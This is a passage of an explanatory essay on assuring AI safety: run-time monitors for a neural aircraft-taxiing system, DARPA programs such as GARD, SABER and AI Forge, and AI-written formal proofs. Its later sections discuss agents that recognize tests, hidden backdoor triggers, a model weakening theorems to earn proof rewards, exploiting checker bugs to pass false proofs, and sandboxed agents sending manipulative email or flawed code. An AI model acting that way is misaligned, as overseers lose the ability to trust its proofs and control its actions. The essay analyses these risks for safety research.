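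Boeing could write a precise requirement for the whole aircraft, to stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline, even though nobody can define a centerline in terms of pixels. Software can check this requirement automatically because a flight simulator records the aircraft's true position.

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested a neural network-based taxiing system in more than 4,000 simulated runs of 30 seconds each. They varied the time of day, clouds, rain and starting position, which could be up to 8 meters from the runway centerline. The aircraft had to get within 1.5 meters of the centerline in 10 seconds and then stay there. It succeeded in 55.2% of the runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

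Some causes were easy to find. The network did badly in early morning light, and it steered the aircraft off the runway where a crossing runway hid the markings. But it also performed erratically on clear afternoons. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture at that time of day, and when they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic behavior disappeared. When they repeated the failed runs using the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimates, the aircraft met the requirement every time, so the fault lay in the network and not in the controller.

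The Berkeley team then retrained the network on pictures from a wider range of conditions. The best version succeeded in 83% of runs and left the runway in 0.6%, but it still couldn't handle the intersection. This large improvement was useful because the failures involved ordinary light and weather rather than artificial changes to a few pixels. The result was still far from what aviation requires: *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure as one in a billion flight hours. The test used deliberately awkward starting positions, so its failure rate would overstate the danger in normal taxiing, but not by enough to close that gap.

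### Leaving the network unproved

Collins Aerospace took a different approach with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota. The team assumed that the network would sometimes be wrong and built a run-time monitor to take over when it was. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes how it works:

1. Three conventional programs estimate the aircraft's distance from the centerline without using the network. The preferred one adds up velocity readings from GPS. Another looks for the painted line with ordinary edge detection, and its results also correct the GPS estimate. If neither is available, the last one adds up acceleration readings.
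2. A selector chooses the estimate that has the highest confidence at that moment.
3. A contingency manager compares the estimate with the safety limits and issues one of three commands: normal, slow or halt.
4. After a slow or halt command, a separate check of whether the camera's picture resembles the training data helps decide when the network may resume.

The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, along with proofs that both components meet their specifications. Cofer also used AADL, AGREE and Resolute, the modeling tools from HACMS, to check the architecture. The proofs ensure that the monitor responds correctly to the estimates it receives, but not that the estimates are right.

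To provoke failures, the team trained a network only on morning pictures and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. It did the same for a network trained only on afternoon pictures and run at noon. Cofer describes individual runs and gives no failure rate, so they show that the design can work but not how often. Boeing also ran live tests on a small aircraft, in which the assurance software steered it around an obstacle and stopped it when something obscured the camera.

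### When the monitor takes over

The US Air Force already uses a similar safeguard for human pilots. In May 2016 a student in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that an automatic system detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, with less than 3,000 feet to spare. The system needed only the aircraft's state and one maneuver that would save it, so nobody had to prove anything about the student.

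The rule for switching is short. Let x be the state of the vehicle, such as its position, speed and heading. Let h(x) be the margin that would remain if the backup controller took over now, and let ε be a small buffer. The command u that reaches the vehicle is then

u = the backup's command if h(x) ≤ ε, and

u = the network's command if h(x) > ε.

(Hobbs and colleagues print the inequality the other way round in one formula, but their text makes clear that the backup acts near the boundary.)

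The difficult part is h. A vehicle can be inside its limit and still be impossible to save. Take a simplified aircraft that must stay within L meters of the centerline. It is c meters from the line, moving at speed v and pointing away from the line at an angle θ, and its brakes slow it at rate b. Suppose the backup brakes in a straight line. The aircraft needs v²/2b meters to stop and moves sideways by that distance times sin θ, so

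h = L − c − (v²/2b) sin θ.

At 10 meters per second, with b = 2 m/s² and an angle of 3 degrees, the aircraft needs 25 meters to stop and drifts sideways by 1.3 meters. If the limit is 10 meters, the monitor must brake before the aircraft is 8.7 meters from the line. At half the speed, the aircraft stops in about 6 meters and drifts by 0.3 meters. The Collins system therefore has a slow command, which restores about a meter of margin and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops.

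For more complicated machines, engineers often can't find a formula for h. The monitor can instead simulate the backup maneuver from the current state many times a second, and intervene when the simulated vehicle gets too close to a limit. It must also check that the maneuver ends in a state the vehicle can safely stay in, such as a car at rest or an airplane circling over clear ground.

This arrangement avoids several of the obstacles to proving things about networks. The proof covers only the monitor and the backup, so it doesn't get harder as the network grows, and engineers don't have to repeat it after retraining. Nobody has to specify what the network should see in each picture. HACMS used partitions for much the same purpose.

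### Where a monitor fails

A monitor is useful only if engineers know a safe action for it to command. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that must stay at least 30 meters from the one leading its formation. It may still be outside 30 meters but closing so fast that no turn, climb or descent can prevent a collision, which leaves the monitor with no safe command. Some machines may have no good fallback at all. Stopping is the obvious choice for a taxiing aircraft, but it is dangerous on a runway where another aircraft is about to land.

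The second phase of Assured Autonomy showed that a fallback can become complicated too. A network planned routes around other aircraft, and a conventional planner supplied an alternative. A monitor predicted where both plans would lead and where the other aircraft would go, then chose between them (Cofer 2023, *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*). The backup therefore had to solve much of the same problem as the network. In 2020 Cofer had already asked whether engineers could make monitors and backups that were simpler to verify than the network. Where they can't, adding a monitor only moves the verification problem to another program.

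In this case the network was simple enough to analyze as well. A verifier confirmed that the network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction. It also found an unintended behavior: the network didn't turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Cofer expects such analysis to help certify networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs, but he doesn't expect it to work for complex vision networks yet.

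Unreliable sensors cause another kind of failure. In the formula for h, an error of two meters in c can use up the whole margin. The Collins team used different kinds of sensors so that one fault would be unlikely to affect all of them, but the estimates still depend on each other. If GPS has drifted and fog hides the painted line, the inertial estimate starts from an inaccurate position and gets worse. A monitor that simulates its backup maneuver also needs an accurate model of the vehicle. Small errors grow during the simulation, so longer maneuvers are harder to predict.

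The third limitation matters most for the more dangerous uses of military AI. Some harms don't correspond to any limit on a measurable quantity. An armed drone whose network mistakes a school bus for a tank can be at a safe height, inside its geofence and far from other aircraft when it fires. A monitor could prevent this only by recognizing the school bus itself, and nobody can write a specification for recognizing one.

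Hobbs and colleagues also warn that a monitor adds cost and parts that can fail, and gives hackers more to attack. They recommend against using one if a simple controller is enough.

Some of this work has uses outside the armed forces. *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* lists a public toolbox, AI safety workshops and a competition for network verifiers among the program's results. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing has tested a machine-learning system for taxiing aircraft with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency to work out rules for safety-related AI.

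### Accidents and enemy attacks

Assured Autonomy mainly addressed accidental failures, and several later DARPA programs address them too. ANSR (Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning) combines learned components with explicit rules that people can inspect, for tasks such as autonomous surveillance. CLARA, which sought proposals until April 2026, also combines learning with rule-based reasoning. Its example uses include medical decisions and supply chains as well as military planning, according to Military Aerospace's *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*.

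AIQ (Artificial Intelligence Quantified) applies to generative AI. DARPA's *AIQ* describes a search for mathematics that could guarantee when a model will or won't show a capability, and explain why. DARPA wants this because a good score on a set of questions doesn't establish that a model could answer simple rewordings of them. The results so far fall well short of this aim. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* describes one contractor's contribution, software that generates new test questions and makes them harder. That should make tests more informative, but it doesn't guarantee how a model will perform on questions outside the tests.

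DARPA also funded GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), a program that studied how enemies might fool AI systems, such as with a sticker that makes a vision system misclassify a tank as a school bus. Earlier defenses were brittle, partly because researchers had designed each one against a particular attack. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, said that GARD's researchers had worked with Google on some of the new defenses and released open-source tools to "raise defenses broadly". DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that DARPA also gave the tools to the Pentagon's AI office. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the program was ending.

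GARD is a good example of military research with general use, since a company that makes self-driving cars also has to worry about stickers on road signs. But it left open how vulnerable AI is on the battlefield. DARPA's *SABER* states that the security risks there "remain largely unknown", because researchers had mostly tested attacks under controlled conditions. DARPA announced SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a 24-month program to build a red team that attacks autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft in realistic exercises, in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract for part of the work in February 2026, according to Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).

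SABER's tests resemble those in HACMS, where attackers could test an open quadcopter whose weaknesses endangered nobody. But SABER tests battlefield systems, so a detailed list of successful attacks would help an enemy, and the Pentagon would have good reason to keep it from outsiders.

### Systems with unintended aims

Many AI safety researchers worry about loss of control, in which a capable system pursues aims its operators didn't intend and resists their attempts to correct it. This could happen even if every sensor worked and no enemy was involved.

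Defense researchers had noticed the first half of this problem before DARPA made it a priority. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023), co-written by a researcher at the Army Research Laboratory, discusses systems that learn by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. If the reward doesn't match what the designer wanted, the system may collect it without doing the job. The system may also learn the wrong lesson from a correct reward. In the paper's example, a programmer believes an agent has learned to go to a goal, when it has learned to go to a green square. The paper recommends testing for such errors but notes that most research on preventing them used agents in artificial environments, not physical robots.

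*AI Forge* (2026) sets out a research agenda that DARPA developed with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office for AI testing. Eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies helped choose the problems at a workshop in January 2026. The agenda has 15 challenges in three areas: understanding how models reach decisions, controlling models, and protecting them from attack.

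Several of the challenges concern loss of control directly. One is to build models that recognize when they're uncertain and seek human help. Another is to design a sandbox, a restricted environment for an AI agent, for agents that may be untrustworthy because their learned goals differ from their operators'. Checking every action could make the agent too slow, so the agenda suggests requiring advance approval only for risky ones. It also calls for better tests of deception, including for agents that have learned to recognize when they're being tested. One stated purpose is to prepare for "maintaining meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems".

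Some of the work on enemy attacks could also help with loss of control. An attacker can slip altered examples into a model's training data so that it behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger. A model with hidden aims of its own would also behave normally most of the time. Methods that detect planted triggers without access to the altered data might therefore detect hidden aims, although a trigger is probably easier to detect than an aim that nobody planted.

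AI Forge is still more an agenda than a body of results. In late August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes. The projects are to last up to a year and cost from $750,000 to $3 million or somewhat more, according to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Short projects suit a fast-moving field but may not give researchers enough time for the deepest problems. seL4's developers needed five years to design the kernel and finish its first proof, and their problem was easier to state.

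### Will military demand pay for control?

One reason to expect safety research from the military is that commanders can't rely on a system that may ignore orders, and a system with aims of its own is an extreme example. DARPA argues that companies won't do enough of the necessary research because it lacks "immediate commercial payoff", so the government must. It also expects the results to "ultimately benefit the entire field". The LessWrong post supports AI Forge, describing it as a crucial step in getting alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) into government and military systems.

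This argument is partly convincing, since a sandbox that contains a deceptive military agent could probably contain a civilian one, just as a kernel that protects a helicopter can protect a phone. The claim that companies neglect the problem is weaker, because their customers don't want agents that disregard instructions either, and eight AI companies were willing to help write the agenda. Military funding seems most likely to add to commercial work where the customer needs stronger evidence than a company would pay for, as with the helicopter in HACMS.

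A more serious objection is that DARPA's definition of control, like the requirements for the HACMS aircraft, leaves out whether the operator's intentions are good. DARPA defines control as making AI systems "reliably execute human intent", and elsewhere the agenda uses the phrase "operator intent". Control in this sense would still be a major achievement, because a system that follows nobody's intentions is dangerous to everyone. Military customers may also want control only for bounded tasks, such as flying a route or classifying a vehicle. Methods that rely on a known safe action can work well for those tasks but still fail for an AI system that writes code, runs experiments and uses many tools, because nobody can list its safe states in advance.

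DARPA's priorities show how military needs can conflict with control. In its agenda, DARPA asks researchers to correct an agent's behavior without slowing the mission. It also holds that the benefits of letting systems learn continually from new data outweigh the risks. A system that learns in combat may adapt faster to the enemy, but evidence about its past behavior becomes less useful as it changes. A civilian safety agency might have recommended freezing such systems after testing.

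Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gives even more weight to speed. In a January 2026 memo he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. The Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, requires its leading AI projects to give users a first demonstration within six months. Hegseth also named testing and evaluation among the barriers he was "blowing up", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. DARPA is part of the same department, so military demand is evidently mixed, and the Pentagon can fund research on control while refusing to wait for the results.

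Secrecy could keep useful results from outsiders. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the administration and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". In October the White House launched a Super Intelligence Force to carry out an accord with six leading developers. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may let the industry create its own body for safety and security standards. If those standards were secret, they would be of little use to universities or foreign regulators.

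The research programs have been more open. Assured Autonomy and GARD released tools to the public, and CLARA asked for unclassified proposals. AI Forge participants should expect to share their intellectual property with each other, preferably under open-source licenses, according to EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*. Secrecy therefore seems a smaller problem for general methods than for tests of particular weapons or of companies' unreleased models, but those tests may be the best evidence of whether the methods work.

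Safety research could also lead to more dangerous uses of AI by making the systems easier to trust. NSF states as a hypothesis of AI Forge that the research can speed adoption by industry and federal agencies. NSF regards this as a benefit, but anyone who thinks that armies are already adopting AI too fast would see it as a harm. Run-time monitors also speed adoption, because they let engineers put a network on an aircraft without proving that the network is safe. A reliable taxiing system might save lives, but the confidence it creates could persuade a commander to give AI systems tasks that no monitor can supervise.

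How much this matters depends on what limits deployment. DARPA's description of Assured Autonomy presented the lack of guarantees as an obstacle to using autonomous systems in critical military work. If that is still true, better assurance speeds deployment. But if Hegseth's policy works as he intends, the Pentagon will deploy many of these systems with or without good evidence that they are safe. Research on control would then have less effect on the speed of deployment and would do more to reduce harm from systems the Pentagon would have deployed anyway.

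## Do machine-written proofs change the outlook for AI safety?

The amount of work that proofs required shaped most of the technical choices in HACMS. Proving seL4's functional correctness had taken about 20 person-years, so the teams used that one kernel to isolate everything that would have taken too much work to verify. In 2026 language models began to write proofs about ordinary software within weeks. This removes much of the work, but the work was only one of the obstacles to proving that an AI system is safe.

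### Proving seL4 again

People have already proved about 20,000 theorems about seL4, so it is a convenient test for AI. Researchers hide the human proof of a theorem, ask a model for a new one, and check the result with Isabelle.

GPT-4 did badly on an early and fairly easy sample of theorems. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it proved 27.06% of the 340 theorems. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure at 20% and notes that nearly 40% of the theorems needed only a one-line proof. Zhang and colleagues' system, AutoReal, proved 51.67% of 660 theorems from all ten categories of the seL4 proof. Its model has 7 billion parameters, small enough for a contractor with secret code to run on its own computers. The system built by He, Li and colleagues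 proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in another benchmark, on which an earlier system had proved 88 of 1,077 (8%).

The 27%, 52% and 78% figures come from different samples, so they don't form a single trend. The rise from 8% to 77.6% is better evidence of progress because both figures come from the same benchmark.

He and colleagues illustrate the task with a theorem about swapping two capabilities between threads. If the kernel's memory contains no dangling pointers (references to things that no longer exist) before the swap, it must contain none afterward. The human proof is three lines long and relies on a command that people use throughout the seL4 proofs. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro both recognized that the theorem came from seL4, but they misused the command and cited lemmas that don't exist. He and colleagues got further with much smaller models by letting other tools catch the mistakes:

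1. The model looks at what remains to be proved and suggests several next steps.
2. Isabelle tries each step, and a set of rules repairs some of those that fail.
3. Two other tools search for counterexamples. If one turns up, the remaining goal is false, and the system drops that line of attack.
4. The system continues from the most promising state. If it runs out of attempts, an automatic prover tries to finish the job.

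When experts worked together with the system, they had to write 79.8% less of the proof on average.

That saving applies to only one stage of the work, because in these tests somebody had already written the right theorem. The seL4 developers had to discover the kernel's invariants and correct its specifications before they could state the right theorems. The models may also have seen some of the proofs in training, because seL4's proofs have been public since 2014.

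### From tests to proofs

Newer and larger models have verified software that nobody designed for verification. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the startup Theorem announced that Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the work as a response to AI systems that can now easily find and exploit bugs.

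The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run part of a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and look for crashes. A passed fuzz test means that the program didn't crash on the inputs somebody tried. Claude had to prove the corresponding statement about all of them:

For every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.

An assertion is a check that programmers put in their code, such as that a length is never negative. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the project took a few weeks and covered 239 fuzz-test entry points. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs that Claude couldn't verify, so the figure of 239 isn't a success rate.

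Claude's proofs are about the compiled machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. seL4's developers spent two person-years extending most of their proof to the machine code. A typical program in Claude's case had 18,000 machine instructions and needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). OpenNET gives a total of about 180 million lines. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion, but 239 programs at 600,000 lines each come to 143 million, so the lower figure is more plausible.

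Trying to prove the programs correct also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers, and most of these proofs don't address that. They would sit around level 3, memory safety, on the Pentagon's proposed ladder of assurance. But OpenNET also describes two attempts to prove functional correctness. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. In the other, it wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of the language. When the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard one, the results matched in 99.95% of cases, leaving roughly 850 mismatches. These were known edge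 cases, but they show that the proof compares the interpreter only with a description of Python, not with the Python that people use.

The model of the computer is restrictive too. It has a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and a simplified version of Linux, and it runs each program as a single thread. Most servers have x86 processors and run many threads at once. The security firms Zellic and V12 have since closed part of this gap with a proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux, which experts produced with the help of leading AI models (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). This is a useful step because x86 is harder to describe formally than RISC-V, but it doesn't extend the 123 libraries' proofs to x86.

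### Signal

In November 2026 Google DeepMind applied its AlphaProof Code system to the messaging app Signal. Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (2026) reports that the system's agents wrote more than three million lines of proof in Lean and verified the core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives a figure of about 6.5 million lines, possibly because it counts more of the project.

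The DeepMind proof addresses a gap that HACMS left in its vehicles' communications. It targets coding errors in the app, which can break a protocol even when its design is secure.

EconoTimes explains that the proof covers a small test program that uses Signal's code for conversations between two people. It doesn't cover the whole Signal library, let alone the app or the phone, so it doesn't rule out attacks that bypass the cryptography, such as reading messages on the screen of an unlocked phone.

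AI companies, startups and security firms produced these results on real software, and universities produced the seL4 results. DARPA's PROVERS program also aims to make proofs cheaper, but the sudden drop in cost came from general-purpose models that companies had built for other reasons.

### How much cheaper?

Nobody has repeated the whole seL4 project with a modern AI system, so there is no exact figure for how far the cost has fallen. An informal experiment by Dmitriy Traytel, a computer scientist who works on the proof assistant Isabelle, gives some idea. While on vacation, he asked Claude to translate a recent article on financial mathematics into a machine-checked proof. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) describes himself as "quite clueless" about the subject, and he mostly told the model to keep going. After three weeks, using one Claude subscription,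 he had a finished proof of more than 100,000 lines in Isabelle, which the seL4 team had also used.

The original seL4 proof was only about twice as long as the machine-written proof from Traytel's project, but this comparison overstates what the AI achieved. Proof length is a poor measure of work because AI systems can write very long proofs. Traytel's project also started from a theorem that mathematicians had already proved on paper, whereas the seL4 team had to work out why their kernel was correct.

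In a larger project, Claude produced the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude worked largely by itself for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. In 2024, mathematicians led by Kevin Buzzard had begun a multi-year effort to do the same. Here too the model had a proof to follow, but the original runs to 129 pages and took experts months to check, so translating it into Lean was far from mechanical.

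Machine-written proofs should help most with maintenance, which once took the seL4 team a person-year for a single new feature. If a model can rewrite a broken proof over a weekend, frequent updates are no longer a reason to avoid verification. It would also matter less that people can't read the proof, since they wouldn't have to repair it by hand.

### Who checks the checker?

No one will ever read 180 million lines of proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that this is fine and that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models. If a model produces an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model generates another. Because the checker is a small program, he thought it was virtually impossible for an invalid proof to pass.

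In August 2026, Lean's developers published two accounts of soundness bugs in its proof checker, which they call a kernel (unrelated to an operating system kernel). A soundness bug could let the checker accept an invalid proof. This is the worst kind of flaw a checker can have, because from one false theorem, such as 0 = 1, anyone can prove any other statement, including that a buggy program is correct. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities, including ones in Lean's checker.

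The developers responded by adding four more checkers, so that users can run a proof through all of them:

- Claude wrote one, called con-leche, together with a proof that it is consistent, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. If ordinary set theory is consistent, con-leche's algorithm can't accept a proof of 0 = 1.
- That proof doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and proved that the result, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The same compiler bug is very unlikely to affect both.
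- The remaining two, nanoda and lean4lean, are separate implementations. The verification of lean4lean should be complete within months.

The official checker, which had the bugs, also checked the proof about con-leche, so the verification is circular. However, the proof would be worthless only if it depended on one of the bugs remaining in the official checker, and other checkers can examine it too. Kleppmann's argument now needs a qualification because, although a simple mistake by a model is very unlikely to pass as a proof, a model trying to get a false proof accepted could exploit a bug in the checker, especially if it is better than people at finding flaws in software. HACMS treated proof checkers as the most reliable part of the process, but a proof from an untrusted AI system may be an attack on the checker.

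De Moura says the current way of running separate checkers doesn't scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

### Who checks the specification?

Even a perfect checker can't tell whether anyone should care about the theorem. *log who watches the watchers* gives an example from a compression library, written and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is, in simplified form,

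decompress(compress(d)) = d, for all data d smaller than one gigabyte.

The theorem does not require the program to save any space, so a program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it. The theorem also covers only files that the library itself compressed, and not files that someone designed to cause trouble, which are the ones that matter for security.

People who write such a theorem at least know what they meant, but language models can introduce errors that are harder to spot. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which researchers gave a model the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The model was supposed to translate the claim faithfully into Lean, so that an attempt to prove it would fail. Instead, it added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false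 claim became provable, because anything follows logically from an impossible assumption.

In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of its statements as well formed, but only 60.5% meant the same as the original. AI models have similar trouble describing software. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that many cloud services rely on, it returned more or less the textbook version of the algorithm Etcd uses. This formal model passed every check but had little to do with the actual code. Leading AI models almost always wrote grammatical descriptions, but these scored only about 46% on matching the code.

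Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with these problems, so they have an interest in stressing them. But the studies they cite support their point. They also note that an agent rewarded for finishing a proof can earn the reward by weakening the theorem.

Anthropic and Theorem avoided most of this trouble by choosing a property that is hard to get wrong. "Does not crash" means nearly the same thing for every program, and people had already written the fuzz tests. The proofs are also about the machine code, so no AI system had to describe what the code does. For more ambitious properties, people still need to read and approve the specification. seL4's specification ran to 4,900 lines, which a team can review with some effort. A buyer who orders proofs for a thousand different programs would need a thousand reviews, and finding reviewers is now likely to be harder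 than getting proofs.

### Securing the software around an AI system

An AI system consists of a trained network and a large amount of ordinary software. That software stores the network's weights, controls which tools the system may use, records what the system does, and keeps it inside a sandbox. People or AI systems wrote this software, so the methods of HACMS apply to it directly, and it has become much cheaper to verify.

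Machine-written proofs could matter a lot for loss of control. A sandbox has to withstand whatever is running inside it, and a capable AI agent may be very good at finding holes. The closest precedent is the 2015 helicopter test, in which the Red Team attacked from inside the Linux partition, where an AI agent would now take its place. seL4's integrity theorem covers any program, so it applies whether a person or a machine wrote the attack. With today's tools, developers could also try to verify parts that HACMS left unproved, such as the network component.

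Verified software could also protect an AI company from outsiders trying to steal a model's weights. A thief can run the model without any of the company's safeguards, and thieves exploit the same kinds of software flaws as other attackers.

The software in data centers is harder to verify than the libraries, though. It runs on many processors at once, and according to OpenNET, the risks that Anthropic's proofs don't cover include errors involving multiple threads and faulty hardware. A bigger limitation is that an AI agent is useful only if it can affect something outside its sandbox. An agent that may send email or submit code can send a manipulative email or submit code with a hidden flaw without breaking any rule the sandbox enforces. The helicopter's camera software had a similar loophole, but it sent only navigation data, which is much easier to check than an argument or a computer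 program.

Letting the confined AI system write the specification of its own sandbox would also be unwise. It could write the proof, provided that several independent checkers examined the proof and people or another trusted system had approved the theorem.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers hope to go beyond the sandbox and prove that what an AI system does in the world is safe. The best-known proposal is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues published in 2024. Max Tegmark was one of the co-authors. It has three parts:

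- a **world model**, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world;
- a **safety specification**, which defines the effects that are acceptable;
- a **verifier**, which produces a proof that the AI system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Suppose an AI system has to write a program that controls the gate of a reservoir. The world model states that rain and rivers raise the water by at most 3 centimeters an hour, and that an open gate lowers it by 4. The safety specification is that the water must stay below the 100-centimeter mark. The AI system proposes to open the gate whenever the water is at 90 or above, and to close it otherwise. The verifier considers one hour at a time:

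- If the level is below 90, the gate is closed. The water rises by at most 3, so it stays below 93.
- If the level is between 90 and 93, the gate is open. The water changes by at most 3 − 4 = −1, so it falls.

A reservoir that starts below 93 therefore stays below 93 forever, and the program is safe. Verification didn't require examining the neural network that wrote the program, so it doesn't matter how large or incomprehensible the network is.

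The guarantee can also be a probability. Suppose hydrologists estimate that the chance of the inflow exceeding 3 centimeters in any given hour is at most one in ten million. A year has 8,760 hours, so the chance that the assumption fails at least once in a year is at most 8,760 ÷ 10,000,000, or less than one in a thousand.

The mathematics in this example is easy, and machines that could write proofs easily would make it manageable for much more complicated controllers. The critics mainly object to the other two parts. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that people will not get strong guarantees about how AI systems behave in the physical world, only about rough approximations of that world over short periods. The guarantee in the example depends on the figure of 3 centimeters, so if a dam upstream bursts, the reservoir overflows even though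 the proof is valid.

Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't need to be exact. Engineers could assume an inflow of 10 centimeters and build a bigger gate, and a run-time monitor could raise an alarm when the measured inflow exceeds the assumption. People have good reason to trust bridges and aircraft, which also depend on cautious approximations. This reply is convincing for reservoirs, power grids and other systems that engineers already know how to model, but much weaker for an AI system that talks to people, because nobody has a cautious upper limit on what a person might do after reading what it writes.

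The safety specification has the same problem. A specification for the water level is easy to write, but nobody can write one for "harmless answer", and the same difficulty applies to other learned systems that work with language. Supporters could answer that society should use AI mainly for tasks where people can write the specification, and that much of AI's benefit might come from such tasks, including new medicines and better-run factories. But companies already sell general-purpose agents to customers who like them, so a safer, narrower alternative would have to compete with those agents or rely on governments to restrict them. Better proofs don't reduce that political difficulty.

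AI systems might help to write the world models as well as the proofs, but the results for Etcd are discouraging. An AI system that can't reliably describe a database, even when given all the source code, is unlikely to produce a trustworthy description of a city or an economy. This may improve quickly, as proof-writing did. However, a checker detects a wrong proof immediately, whereas a wrong world model may go unnoticed until something breaks.

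In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government agency modeled partly on DARPA, began a £59 million program called Safeguarded AI under Dalrymple's direction. The program set out to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to check the actions of other AI systems in areas such as energy and transport. ARIA has since appointed Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS, as its chief executive. As a civilian agency, ARIA could ask for specifications that also protect the people downstream of the reservoir from its operator, a kind of protection the HACMS aircraft team didn't attempt.

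Cheap proofs also strengthen the case for Tegmark's suggestion that people use neural networks to write programs and then run only the programs. When HACMS began, the expense alone would have ruled this out. Claude has since written a Python interpreter and its proof, and an AI system could write insulin pump software the same way once doctors had defined the dangerous doses. The method still doesn't work for chatbots and pedestrian detectors, because they lack a specification.
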